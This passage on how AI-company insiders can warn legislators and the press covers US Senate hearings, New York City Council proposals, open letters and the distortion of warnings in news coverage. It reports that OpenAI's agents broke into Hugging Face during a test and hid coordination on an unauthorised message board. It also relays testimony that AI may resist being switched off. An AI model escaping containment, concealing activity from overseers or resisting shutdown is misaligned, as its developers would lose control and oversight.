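Lawmakers can respond to a danger that existing law doesn't cover by passing a new law. This makes a legislature a more natural recipient than a regulator for a warning from someone like the pretraining researcher, who objects to lawful training. The main drawback is that legislatures are slow. By September 2024, one US Senate subcommittee had held six hearings on AI in less than two years, according to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, and several witnesses had told it that AI could cause a catastrophe. Two years later, binding AI safeguards were still stalled in Congress.

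### Four routes to lawmakers

An employee who wants to approach Congress confidentially usually starts with staff, who research subjects, draft bills and prepare questions for hearings. Before sending any details, the employee, or preferably their lawyer, can describe the problem in general terms and ask how the office would protect the employee's name. Freedom of information law does not cover Congress, but congressional offices generally have no legal duty, as the SEC does, to keep a source's identity secret. Staff may also want publicity. In July 2024 Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave reporters a letter in which OpenAI employees complained to the SEC about the company's contracts, though the employees stayed anonymous.

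Anyone can send a committee written evidence without an invitation. The official record of the Senate Judiciary Committee's May 2023 hearing, *Oversight of A.I.*, lists letters from companies, campaign groups and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. A committee decides whether to publish what it receives, so this route is unsuitable for confidential material.

A committee can also invite someone to testify. Witnesses normally submit a written statement, summarise it in about five minutes and then take questions, and they may get more in writing afterwards. Testimony suits people who are willing to be named and can defend their claims under questioning. Lying to a congressional committee is a crime.

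The last route is a subpoena, a legal order to testify or hand over documents. Committees mostly use subpoenas against people who refuse to cooperate, but a willing witness sometimes asks for one. A private confidentiality agreement does not normally excuse a witness from a congressional subpoena, so a company has more difficulty punishing testimony that the law required. A lawyer should still check what the subpoena covers, because it may not protect a witness who volunteers more than it demands.

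### What lawmakers can and cannot do

A legislative committee can question a chief executive in public or demand documents because it is considering a new law, whereas a regulator has to connect a warning to an existing one. Legislatures also decide how much money testing bodies receive. If a law has a gap, as SB 53 did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, only the legislature can amend it.

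A committee cannot order a company to delay a release. In Congress, a bill normally has to pass both chambers and get the president's signature. Even in California, where one party controls the legislature and the governor's office, Senator Scott Wiener introduced his first frontier AI bill in February 2024, and SB 53 took effect nearly two years later. An engineer whose company will release an incompletely tested model in two weeks could at most hope that a lawmaker would call the company or send it a public letter.

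### The hearings of 2023

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by a clone of his voice. Tech Brew (2023) reported that he called the hearing the first in a series "intended to write the rules of AI".

Sam Altman told the senators that OpenAI had tried to be clear about the size of the risks. The Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023) describes his proposal for a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems. Altman said he held no equity in OpenAI, but the company still had an interest in the outcome, because a licence would cost a small rival proportionally more. That does not make the proposal wrong, but it gave senators reason to ask who would set the licence conditions.

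Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, was one of the best-known critics of the companies' approach. He wanted an international body for AI safety and a federal agency that could review systems before release, according to Fox News' *Altman discusses his ‘greatest fears’ for AI at Senate hearing* (2023). Four weeks later, in *Replies to Senate Queries* (Marcus, 2023), he wrote that the fundamental challenge was the speed of AI relative to government. His commercial interest was less direct than Altman's, though ITPro Today described him as chief executive of Robust AI.

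IBM's Christina Montgomery was much less alarmed. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (2023), she focused on bias, misinformation and misuse, and said AI systems were "within our control today". She opposed a six-month pause and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as credit decisions, instead of the technology itself. Under her proposal, companies would have to assess the effects of high-risk uses and tell people when they were dealing with an AI system. Montgomery (2023) later argued in The Hill against creating a new agency.

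IBM sells AI to other businesses, so rules about how AI is used would place many of the duties on its customers. Such rules would also miss some of the dangers that matter most to insiders at frontier developers. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before anyone had put them to a regulated use.

The subcommittee's hearing on 25 July 2023 covered catastrophic risk in much more depth. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive described six months of work with biosecurity experts on whether AI could help someone carry out a biological attack. Existing models could fill in some of the difficult steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated from recent progress and saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of these steps within two or three years unless developers added safeguards.

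He gave senators only a general summary in public and offered them private briefings on the details. An employee could do the same, since this approach warned lawmakers of the danger without giving the public the missing steps.

Amodei's forecast has held up fairly well. In May 2025, within the period he had given, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons. The safeguards were a precaution and did not prove that the model could provide that help.

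Amodei asked Congress to make new models pass safety tests before release, secure the supply of AI chips and fund research on measurement. He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially. Anthropic had a stake in these proposals. It would have to pass the tests, though it was already preparing for them, and Google was one of its backers, as The Jerusalem Post noted. Amodei himself asked why anyone who believed in such risks would build the technology. He answered that the benefits would be profound, that stopping in the United States would hand the technology to adversaries, and that research on powerful models was often the best way to make them safe.

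Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, warned that people might lose control of AI within a few years. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he reasoned that an AI system pursuing almost any goal might adopt the subgoal of not being switched off. Developers cannot specify a goal perfectly, and they might discover an error in a very capable system's goal only after the system had done irreparable harm.

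Bengio named four things governments could influence: who has access to powerful AI, how well its goals match human intentions, how capable it is, and what it can do in the world. His proposals included licences for people working with the most capable systems, registration of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, independent audits, criminal penalties, and a treaty with a supporting UN agency. He led an academic AI institute and wanted research spending on the scale of the space programme, which would benefit his field, though he had no frontier model to sell.

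Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who researches how to control AI, told senators that AI more capable than humans could lead to extinction. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he proposed setting basic safety requirements and removing any system that violated them from the market. He also argued that language models may be forming objectives of their own that nobody can inspect.

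Lawmakers did not necessarily take away what the witnesses most wanted them to hear. *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, the account of the July hearing from the office of its chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, starts with election security. *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, emphasises supply chains, the movement of jobs abroad and the power of big technology companies. These are legitimate subjects, but a witness who came to talk about loss of control would have to connect it to concerns the senators already had.

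### The insiders' hearing of September 2024

No ordinary employee of an AI company testified at either hearing. On 17 September 2024 the subcommittee heard from Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher; Margaret Mitchell, who had founded an AI ethics team at Google; and David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta. All four had left those roles, so none was risking a current job.

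Saunders made the most specific new allegation. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he told senators that OpenAI had gone long periods with security weaknesses that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, steal its most advanced models. He described the weaknesses in the past tense and gave no instructions for exploiting them, so the disclosure was proportionate. Senators could have checked the allegation by asking OpenAI for its security records.

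Saunders also believed that OpenAI had repeatedly put release ahead of rigorous testing. He asked for outside testing before and after release, and for a clear point of contact and legal protection for insiders.

In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), Toner told senators that people inside AI companies took human-level AI seriously as a near-term goal, while policymakers tended to see it as science fiction or marketing. She warned that companies could limit their safety work to fit a launch date, when they should set the date according to a clear safety standard. She concluded from her time on OpenAI's board that internal safeguards are fragile "when money is on the line".

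Toner asked Congress for mandatory disclosure of safety tests, internal use and incidents, along with whistleblower protection and licensed auditors. She favored auditors as a compromise between secrecy and full publication, because companies can show them confidential evidence. She did not ask Congress to stop AI development.

*Written Testimony* (Mitchell, 2024) traces the problem to what companies reward. Google rewarded people for launching products with promotions and pay rises, but nobody was promoted for preventing a bad headline. Mitchell wanted companies to document their training data and foreseeable harms before development, and stronger protection for workers who disclose high-risk systems. She thought the documentation would help with both present harms and extreme risks, because a model is most likely to behave dangerously if its training data contains similar behaviour. But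 she acknowledged disagreement over whether models can also behave in ways that resemble nothing in their data. If they can, documenting the data will miss some of the worst unexpected behaviour.

Harris argued in *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris* (2024) that voluntary restraint fails because a less responsible company takes the business. For example, Facebook reduced viral videos in 2018, TikTok filled the gap, and Facebook then had to promote the same kind of video to compete. Harris wanted companies to be liable for their products and AI-generated content to carry labels that are hard to remove.

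The insiders agreed with the 2023 witnesses that rules were needed, but they could also tell senators what companies did when outsiders weren't watching. Three of the four insiders asked for better whistleblower protection, which was not a main proposal of any of the six witnesses in 2023.

### Which proposals became law

The witnesses' ideas have fared very differently. The table gives the position in autumn 2026, mainly under the laws described earlier.

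| Proposal | Witnesses who supported it | Position in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licences, reviews or tests before release | Altman, Marcus, Amodei, Bengio | SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require official approval |
| Removing unsafe systems from the market | Russell | The European Commission can do this |
| Independent audits | Amodei, Bengio, Toner | Removed from SB 53 before it passed; leading developers have made a voluntary commitment |
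| Disclosure of safety practices and incidents | Toner, Saunders | SB 53 requires some; the RAISE Act was due to follow in January 2027 |
| Whistleblower protection | Toner, Saunders, Mitchell | SB 53 protects some staff; a federal bill was pending |
| Rules for particular uses | Montgomery | The EU's AI Act includes them |

A law can match earlier testimony without having been caused by it. The EU had proposed its AI Act two years before Montgomery testified. SB 1047, Wiener's earlier AI bill, already protected whistleblowers when California's legislature passed it in August 2024, three weeks before the insiders' hearing. Toner and Saunders may have strengthened the case for SB 53, but they could not have given Wiener the idea of protecting whistleblowers.

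The 2023 hearings had a more visible effect on a federal proposal. That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law that included licences and an independent oversight body, much as Altman and Bengio had suggested. Microsoft's president praised it in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023). When Saunders testified a year later, he was still asking Congress to enact parts of it.

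In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report large training runs and the results of their safety tests. Toner urged Congress to put reporting requirements of this kind into statute, which would have made them much harder to undo. Congress did not, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

Harris had the most direct connection to a law, though not through his testimony. He had helped write two California bills on election deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images), and Newsom signed both on the day of the Senate hearing. A federal judge struck them down in 2025. Helping staff draft a bill may still do more than testifying, although it takes longer and gets less attention.

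Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act is harder to trace to the testimony. He introduced it eight months after the insiders' hearing, and he sat on the parent committee. But his office had received the OpenAI employees' complaint two months before that hearing. Their private evidence about OpenAI's contracts is at least as likely to have influenced the bill as the public testimony is.

### The response to Jacob Coxon

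Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warned that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) found that his warning drew a wider response from lawmakers than earlier ones from OpenAI and Anthropic staff, including from some who rarely took part in debates about AI.

Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Most were Democrats. Their proposals differed greatly:

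- Representative Ted Lieu promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems.
- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, an idea that Lieu had also put privately to the House Democratic leadership.
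- Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, called for a special session of Congress.

Senator Ted Cruz said he was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Thune had told Reuters in July that he had been working on the legislation "for quite a while", so Coxon did not prompt that bill, though he may have made it easier to pass. Lieu's bill was also ready before lawmakers began responding to Coxon. A public warning seems most useful to lawmakers when someone has already written a bill they can support.

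Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November election, and Speaker Mike Johnson planned a vote on data centres but not on a broader AI law. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided whether to support a select committee. Some members disliked the idea because it might take work from existing committees, but most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support.

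Republican senators had blocked attempts to fast-track AI safety bills, so any federal response in 2026 would probably have to come after the election, perhaps through the annual defence bill. Many Democrats promised to act in 2027 if they gained a majority. SB 53 and the RAISE Act were signed in 2025, so neither was a response to Coxon.

### When an extreme prediction costs credibility

Not everyone who heard Coxon took the warning seriously. The senior Democrat on one House committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. The lawmaker supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn about the subject.

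This is one lawmaker's opinion, and the wider reaction suggests that Coxon's prediction drew attention that milder warnings had not. But a committee also needs something it can check, such as an incident in which a company's models escaped from a test. A member who doubts that AI could kill everyone may still want to know why that happened.

Brad Carson, president of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, took that approach in *The people building the most powerful AI* (2026). Carson described how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board before the Hugging Face break-in, and tried to hide what they did. He then asked Congress to require companies to report serious incidents in internal testing, preserve the logs, and give independent auditors continuing access. The research groups METR and Redwood Research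 investigated the break-in, but OpenAI decided when they could do so and how much they could examine.

A lawmaker could support all of this without believing that extinction is likely. The approach is less useful to the pretraining researcher who wants all training to stop, since reporting rules would not achieve that. The researcher could honestly present the rules as a first step, but should not hide the larger aim from a lawmaker who asks.

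### New York City's hearing

The New York City Council moved faster than Congress, scheduling a hearing for 5 October, less than a month after Coxon's warning. Council Speaker Julie Menin asked Coxon to testify. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, were also expected. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) listed representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta on the programme.

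Three of those companies agreed to appear after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and Meta had agreed earlier. The Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI division, which had not answered its requests. A city legislature could therefore put former employees and their old companies in the same room within weeks, which a researcher could not have arranged alone.

The Council was considering bills that would:

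- give whistleblowers a share of any penalties that their reports helped to recover from AI companies;
- let people harmed by AI sue developers in some circumstances;
- require outside validation of some AI systems before anyone deployed them in the city.

The first proposal resembles the SEC's awards and could compensate people who lose valuable equity. But it pays only for violations, so someone who reported a lawful danger would get nothing. The third proposal could affect developers that want New York customers, but it would do little about a model that a company trains and uses internally in San Francisco.

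### Senator Moreno's letter

On the day scheduled for the New York hearing, Republican Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" to AI. Stan (2026) reported in *'Panic-inducing': Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic's Dario Amodei* that Moreno's letter cited Coxon and the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. It also quoted Amodei's statement that he agreed with Coxon on far more than he disagreed on.

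Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Moreno asked how it could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. He wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could defend the country against the threats he described.

Moreno had found a real tension. Amodei had tried to answer a similar question in 2023, and his answer depends on whether Anthropic makes AI safer than it would otherwise be. Senators could usefully test that claim. But asking the company to sound less worried would not make its models safer, and securities law requires companies to tell investors about material risks. If Anthropic's leaders believe that catastrophe is a serious possibility, they should not hide that belief before selling shares.

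A lawmaker can also use an insider's warning against the insider's purpose. Coxon wanted companies to slow down, and in the letter Moreno cited him as evidence that Anthropic was causing panic. Witnesses cannot prevent this, but they can make it harder by stating in writing exactly what they want lawmakers to do.

### How executives shape what lawmakers hear

Risk warnings from company executives have credibility that employees' warnings may lack. Toner quoted Altman and Amodei on the possibility of catastrophe, which made it difficult for senators to dismiss the danger as a disappointed former director's personal theory. Executives can also give lawmakers technical evidence that nobody outside the company has.

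They have as much influence over what lawmakers see as the solution. Two of the three witnesses in May 2023 were company executives, and they disagreed about licensing in ways that suited their businesses. That September, Senator Chuck Schumer held a closed meeting attended mostly by technology executives. According to Just Security's *U.S. Senate AI Hearings Highlight Increased Need for Regulation*, everyone there agreed that government should play a role in regulating AI, but the form of regulation remained "elusive", so the agreement committed nobody to a specific policy.

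Harris warned senators that executives who ask for regulation often oppose the regulations actually proposed. He had repeatedly seen technology lobbyists arrive late and change "shall" to "may", which makes a requirement optional. OpenAI's position has changed over time. Altman proposed licences in 2023, then told another Senate committee in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI opposed SB 53 and later asked California to strengthen it. The day after Coxon's warning, the company said it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements.

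Some of these changes may be sincere, since OpenAI's own agents had just broken into another company. But after such changes, a general promise of support is a poor guide to what a company will accept. Lawmakers would learn more by asking an executive to endorse specific wording, and by asking someone who has worked on safety at the company whether that wording would have changed a recent decision.

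An insider who does not want to appear in public can help by giving staff a precise question. The engineer from the earlier example might suggest that a senator ask an executive whether and when the company tested the final version of its model for hacking ability. The executive would have to answer on the record, and a false answer could be a crime.

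## Warning through the press and open letters

Journalists can report a danger even when no one has broken a law, and they don't need a legal mandate or a majority of votes. They can't order a company to act, but publicity can change what executives, officials and customers do, as it probably did when Microsoft blocked some of the prompts that Shane Jones had identified. An employee who talks to a newspaper in the United States usually has no whistleblower protection, so how they do it matters a great deal.

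### Four ways to go public

An employee can give documents to a journalist in confidence, give an interview under their own name, write a signed essay or join a collective letter.

| Form | Who controls the wording | What outsiders can check | How exposed the speaker is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential source with documents | The journalist and editors | The documents, if the outlet publishes or describes them | Unnamed, but the company can look for whoever had access |
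| Named interview | The journalist chooses the quotations, and an editor usually writes the headline | The speaker's job and record, but often not the claims | Fully |
| Signed essay | The writer, though an editor may cut the text and write the headline | Any public evidence that the writer cites | Fully |
| Collective letter | The organisers, within what the signatories will accept | Who signed, but rarely the evidence behind their views | Shared with others, and some letters allow anonymous signatures |

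A confidential source should agree on terms with a reporter before saying anything sensitive, because the reporter may refuse a request for confidentiality made afterwards. A careful reporter will then look for a second source and ask the company to respond. California law lets journalists refuse to name their sources in court, but a company can still search its own records for people who had seen a leaked document, as it can after an anonymous internal report.

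An essay gives the writer more room to explain. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, announced her resignation from OpenAI in a February 2026 New York Times essay about the company's plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, she argued that people tell chatbots about their health, relationships and beliefs, and that advertising based on those conversations could manipulate them. The plan was already public, so readers could assess her argument without leaked documents.

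### Documents from Facebook and OpenAI

Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook are a good model of a documented warning. Haugen was a product manager who had worked on election misinformation and similar problems. She copied thousands of pages of internal research before leaving in May 2021, and gave documents to the Wall Street Journal, which began a series of articles that September. Her lawyers filed at least eight complaints with the SEC, arguing that Facebook had misled investors. In early October she revealed her name on television, and two days later she testified to a Senate subcommittee.

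The documents were most useful when Facebook disputed the reporting. The Journal had quoted an internal slide's finding that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls. Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems, and it published two of the slide decks with its own comments. The correction mattered because it reduced the number of girls affected. But readers could still see from the documents that the company's own researchers had found harm, which they could not have established from an interview with Haugen alone.

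Facebook suspended its plans for a children's version of Instagram before Haugen had revealed her name. Dozens of states sued its parent company in 2023 over harm to young users, though they also drew on their own investigations. Her complaints to the SEC have led to no publicly known penalty.

Haugen took far more material than any single allegation required. Her lawyers reduced the harm by giving Congress redacted copies, and journalists chose what to print. Someone doing the same at an AI company would need to be more selective, because a large set of files could include prompts that defeat safeguards or details that would help someone steal the model's weights.

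Documents also forced OpenAI to act on its exit agreements. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, Kokotajlo wrote on an internet forum on 11 May 2024 that he had refused to sign one, and Vox published an investigation on 17 May. OpenAI contacted him within three hours. The next day Sam Altman promised that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity, and said he had not known that the agreements allowed it. Vox then reported evidence that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the terms. The documents were especially effective because anyone could read a contract without judging how dangerous AI was.

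### Geoffrey Hinton's interview

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, gave his warning in an interview under his own name. On 1 May 2023 the New York Times reported that he had left Google and regretted some of his life's work. Fortune (2023) highlighted his fear that "bad actors" would misuse AI and his description of Google as a "proper steward" of it.

The same day, Hinton objected that the Times reporter, Cade Metz, had implied that he left Google to criticise it. In a tweet reproduced in Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google* (2023), he said he had left so that he could discuss AI's dangers without considering how this affected Google, and that Google had "acted very responsibly". According to Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, he then wrote that he might have over-reacted and was "just correcting a nuance".

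Hinton objected to an implied motive, not a false quotation, so checking his quotations before publication might not have prevented the problem. He was also famous enough for other outlets to report his correction. A junior researcher would be wise to publish a short statement on the same day as an interview, giving their reason for speaking in one sentence that a reporter can quote.

### Three collective letters

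Four weeks later, Hinton joined other AI scientists and executives in signing a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* lists Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei among the signatories, and says the organisers verified signatories by e-mail or personal contact. According to the preamble in AlterNet's *Scientists and tech leaders sign open letter*, the organisers kept the statement short to make it easier for people to voice concerns about severe risks.

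Politicians were already paying attention to AI risk when the statement appeared. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that the organisers timed it to coincide with a meeting between American and European officials. Eight days later, Britain announced the first global summit on AI safety. But the prime minister had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei the week before the statement, and that private meeting may have mattered as much as the statement did. The statement named no policy, so executives could sign it without changing what they did.

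The letter of June 2024 made much more specific demands. AIWI counts 13 signatories, of whom 11 were current or former OpenAI employees and two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they explained that ordinary whistleblower protections concentrate on illegal activity, while governments did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. They called on AI companies to accept four principles:

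- Companies should not use non-disparagement agreements, or threaten anyone's vested equity, to stop criticism about risks.
- They should provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They should support a culture in which staff can criticise them openly, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
- They should not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

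The last principle amounts to a form of exhaustion, though the signatories wanted employees to remain free to go public until companies had created an adequate anonymous process. The signatories also accepted proportionality, agreeing that employees should not release confidential information unnecessarily.

California has adopted part of this programme. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process, but it does not protect public disclosure. The letter was not solely responsible for these changes. TechTarget's *Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws* reported that California's Senate had passed an earlier bill with whistleblower provisions the month before the letter appeared, and OpenAI had already dropped its worst exit terms by then. AIWI links later legislation to both the letter and the revelations about those terms, but their effects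 are hard to separate.

Lawyers interviewed by TechTarget disagreed about how well the law protected the signatories. Stephen Kohn, who represents whistleblowers, said that about 45 states, including California, prohibit some dismissals that violate public policy, and he thought this would protect someone who raised a valid concern about catastrophe. Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor, saw little federal protection unless the concern fell into a category such as securities fraud. California courts generally require the policy to be based on an existing law, so an employee who relied on Kohn's view might not be protected. Some of the named signatories have done well since. Neel Nanda still leads a team at Google DeepMind, and William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler now work at Anthropic.

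On 28 July 2026, many more people signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August there were 1,324 (Willison, 2026). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed, so most employees who signed were agreeing with their leaders rather than defying them.

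In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributes this support partly to the letter's careful wording. People could sign if they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, even if they opposed slowing down now or disagreed about the likelihood of extinction. In an early count he cites, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, based on rough employee numbers from LinkedIn. Senior people were far more likely to sign.

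Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence, thought the letter's careful wording played down the danger. He compared its opening, which called a better future possible but "not guaranteed", to engineers praising the commutes a bridge might provide when many experts expected it to collapse. Mowshowitz shared some of this frustration but thought the compromise was worthwhile, because a blunter letter would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories.

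OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Altman later said on a podcast that the world might have to "pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). But OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a week before the letter, and Altman said that incident had affected him viscerally. In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Soares would want much more than that. The letter helped make "pacing" an acceptable word, but people who use it still disagree about whether companies should stop anything.

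### How a warning changes as it spreads

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, and Jacob Coxon, a pretraining researcher there, both published statements when they resigned in 2026. Readers can compare what they wrote with the headlines.

In the letter he reprinted in *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons", but from several connected crises. He also wrote that people at Anthropic "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". In a footnote, he named two internal documents in which he had discussed this and said he could not share them because of confidentiality agreements. He hoped to "explore a poetry degree" and do coaching and community work.

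Coxon posted a seven-message thread on X on 8 September, accusing OpenAI and Anthropic of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". But he was optimistic about coordination, and thought the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between American companies more achievable. He also thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He ended by urging other researchers to call for different conditions.

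Distortion usually begins when an editor selects the most extreme sentence. Many headlines about Sharma quoted "The world is in peril" without the qualification that followed it. His footnote about confidential documents would have given a reporter something to investigate, but it was much less quotable. With Coxon, editors mostly chose his statements about deaths and left out those about coordination. Fortune (2026) complained that his post left the public "unsure what to do next". This was partly fair. He had made proposals, but they were for companies and governments and gave ordinary readers nothing to do.

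Probabilities and conditions tend to disappear next. Coxon gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% within ten years. These were different claims over different periods, and The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* carefully noted that Hubinger's figure was neither a company forecast nor a measurement. Other outlets were less careful about the dates:

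- Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, put words in quotation marks that Coxon had not written. The change more than doubled his time frame and so made the warning milder.
- Italiano (2026), in *Top Anthropic Researcher Quits Over AI Safety Fears*, changed "by the end of the decade" to "by 2030" and promoted Coxon to a "top" researcher.
- Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) kept the word "could", but only readers who went past the headline learned that, in Axios' view, nobody was warning of an imminent threat.

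Retelling can change older warnings too. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes Hinton's 10% to 20% odds of an AI catastrophe to his 2023 interview with the Times. Doyle describes the same odds as a later estimate covering the next 30 years. Without that time frame, readers can't tell whether Hinton was more or less worried than Hubinger.

Labels also shape what readers expect from a story. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a "whistleblower", and The Information's *What Anthropic Doomsayer Jacob Coxon Saw* called him a "doomsayer". Neither word helps readers judge whether he was right. He is a whistleblower in the broad sense, since he publicly disclosed what he saw as a danger at his former company, but many readers will associate the word with secret documents or a crime, and his thread revealed neither. "Doomsayer" invites readers to dismiss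 him.

Coverage can also shift from the danger to the person warning about it. Briefly's *AI researcher says 'world is in peril' and quits to study poetry* presented Sharma's hope of exploring a poetry degree as his reason for leaving, and PC Gamer mocked his letter as an "epic vaguepost". Sharma had made this easier by filling the letter with references to poets and ending it with a poem. Coxon's plain thread gave reporters less personal material, but they soon looked for more. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026) profiled him, and Bolt (2026), in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, wrote that the story had become "a Lot More Complicated".

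Finally, aggregators repeat the altered version and add to it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026) added a "Code Red" alarm that was not in the thread. Harici's *Researcher quits Anthropic and warns AI firms gamble with lives* (2026) compared Coxon's fears with the film *The Terminator*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a machine-written summary in its database of AI incidents, with a disclaimer that it did not represent the OECD's official views (OECD, 2026). A reader who saw all three might think that three organisations had confirmed the warning, although all three accounts came from the same seven posts.

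Some press coverage is still careful. PBS attributed the fear of catastrophe to some of the people working on AI rather than presenting it as a finding. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) reported that the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" wanted tools for a slowdown and kept their condition, "if it ever becomes necessary". That condition was central to the letter, which probably made it harder to leave out.

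### Why Coxon's warning spread so far

Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026). Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had reached about 6 million, and Sharma's letter about 1 million.

Paddo attributes the difference to the response from Coxon's colleagues. Hubinger called him "correct", two other Anthropic researchers called his account "broadly accurate", and Amodei said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed. Companies had mostly stayed silent after earlier resignations. Newton (2026), in *The AI safety vibe shift*, also thought Hubinger had boosted the thread, and noted that his reply alone drew 41 million views. But Hubinger had been giving similar warnings for years without such an audience, so agreement from insiders can't be the whole explanation.

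The public mood had also changed. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. By September, the Hugging Face break-in and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had persuaded more people that the technology might affect them, and fear made the story easy to pass on. Lichtenberg pointed to a backlash against data centres, which became majority opposition in early 2026, around the time Sharma resigned.

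Some critics suspected a planned campaign. According to paddo, they found that the Wall Street Journal had published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and that three AI policy accounts had shared the thread within 15 minutes. Lambert thought Coxon had probably asked advocacy groups for help but called this normal practice. The planning probably helped the thread get started, but it doesn't explain the 169 million views, because many people arrange publicity and very few reach that many.

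Chance may also have mattered. Lichtenberg discusses the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one. Coxon's huge audience is therefore no evidence that he was more likely to be right than Leike or Sharma, and another employee who copied him could not expect the same result.

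### Research on coverage and its effects

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018) examined 760 articles about AI from six British news outlets. Nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) found that, between 2009 and 2018, five newspapers discussed AI's benefits more often than its risks but were more specific about the risks.

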